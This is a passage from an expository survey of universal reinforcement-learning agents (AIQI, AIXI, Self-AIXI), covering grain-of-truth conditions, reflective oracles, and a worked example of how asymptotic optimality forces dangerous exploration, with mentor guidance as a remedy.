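The theorem requires a grain of truth: each mixture must give positive weight to the true distribution of AIQI's returns. In the i.i.d. setting, the corresponding condition concerns only P, which doesn't depend on the agent. But AIQI's returns depend on its later actions, which depend on its predictions and hence on the mixture itself. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. No ordinary computer can run an agent that uses this oracle, but the class of all return-predictors that can be estimated with it contains the one AIQI needs, provided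 the environment can be estimated in the same way and AIQI can break ties at random.

Their proof also repairs an earlier result about Self-AIXI, an agent that learns models of itself and its environment and uses both to predict the value of each action. Elliot Catt and colleagues argued in 2023 that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal, but their proof relied on assumptions that Cole Wyeth later criticized as unjustified. Kim and Lee have the agent take random actions with a fixed probability and prove ε-optimality without those assumptions. Self-AIXI still needs a grain of truth, since its class of policies must include its own.

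AIQI can fail where AIXI succeeds if another agent produced the history. AIQI learns what returns followed from that agent's behaviour, which may be poor. Kim and Lee construct cases in which AIXI succeeds because a self-optimizing policy exists, but AIQI remains more than ε short of optimal.

### Curiosity and survival

Exploring enough to be asymptotically optimal can be dangerous. In an example worked out here, two environments each have a button and a lever that gives a reward of 0.5 per pull. The first press of the button leads to heaven in one environment and hell in the other. The environments are identical until the agent presses the button.

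Let q_t be the probability that the agent presses the button in round t if it hasn't pressed it before. If these probabilities have a finite sum and none of them equals 1, there is a positive probability that the agent never presses. If it never does, its value in the first environment tends to 0.5, while the optimal value is 1. The agent is then not asymptotically optimal there in any of the senses in the table, including, for small ε, the one that allows an error of ε. So an asymptotically optimal agent must press the button with probability one. Since it can't tell the two environments apart before pressing, it also presses with probability one in the second environment and ends up in hell.

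In later work on curiosity, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove the much more general result that, under an assumption about the true environment, any agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability one. Leike and Hutter had already raised a similar concern about an agent that adds exploration to AIXI. To be weakly optimal, this agent must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

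One reply is to aim for Bayes-optimality instead. A Bayes agent that gives heaven a probability below 1/2 never presses the button, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter themselves consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too great. But the agent then depends on its prior again, and if that prior is dogmatic, the dangers that deter it may be imaginary.

Cohen and his co-authors propose that a mentor guide the agent's exploration. This is compatible with Bayes-optimality, since a Bayesian agent can use the mentor's choices as evidence about which actions are safe. They prove that their own mentored agent's performance approaches the mentor's. If the mentor never presses the button, an agent that pulls the lever forever satisfies this guarantee, even in the environment where the button leads to heaven.
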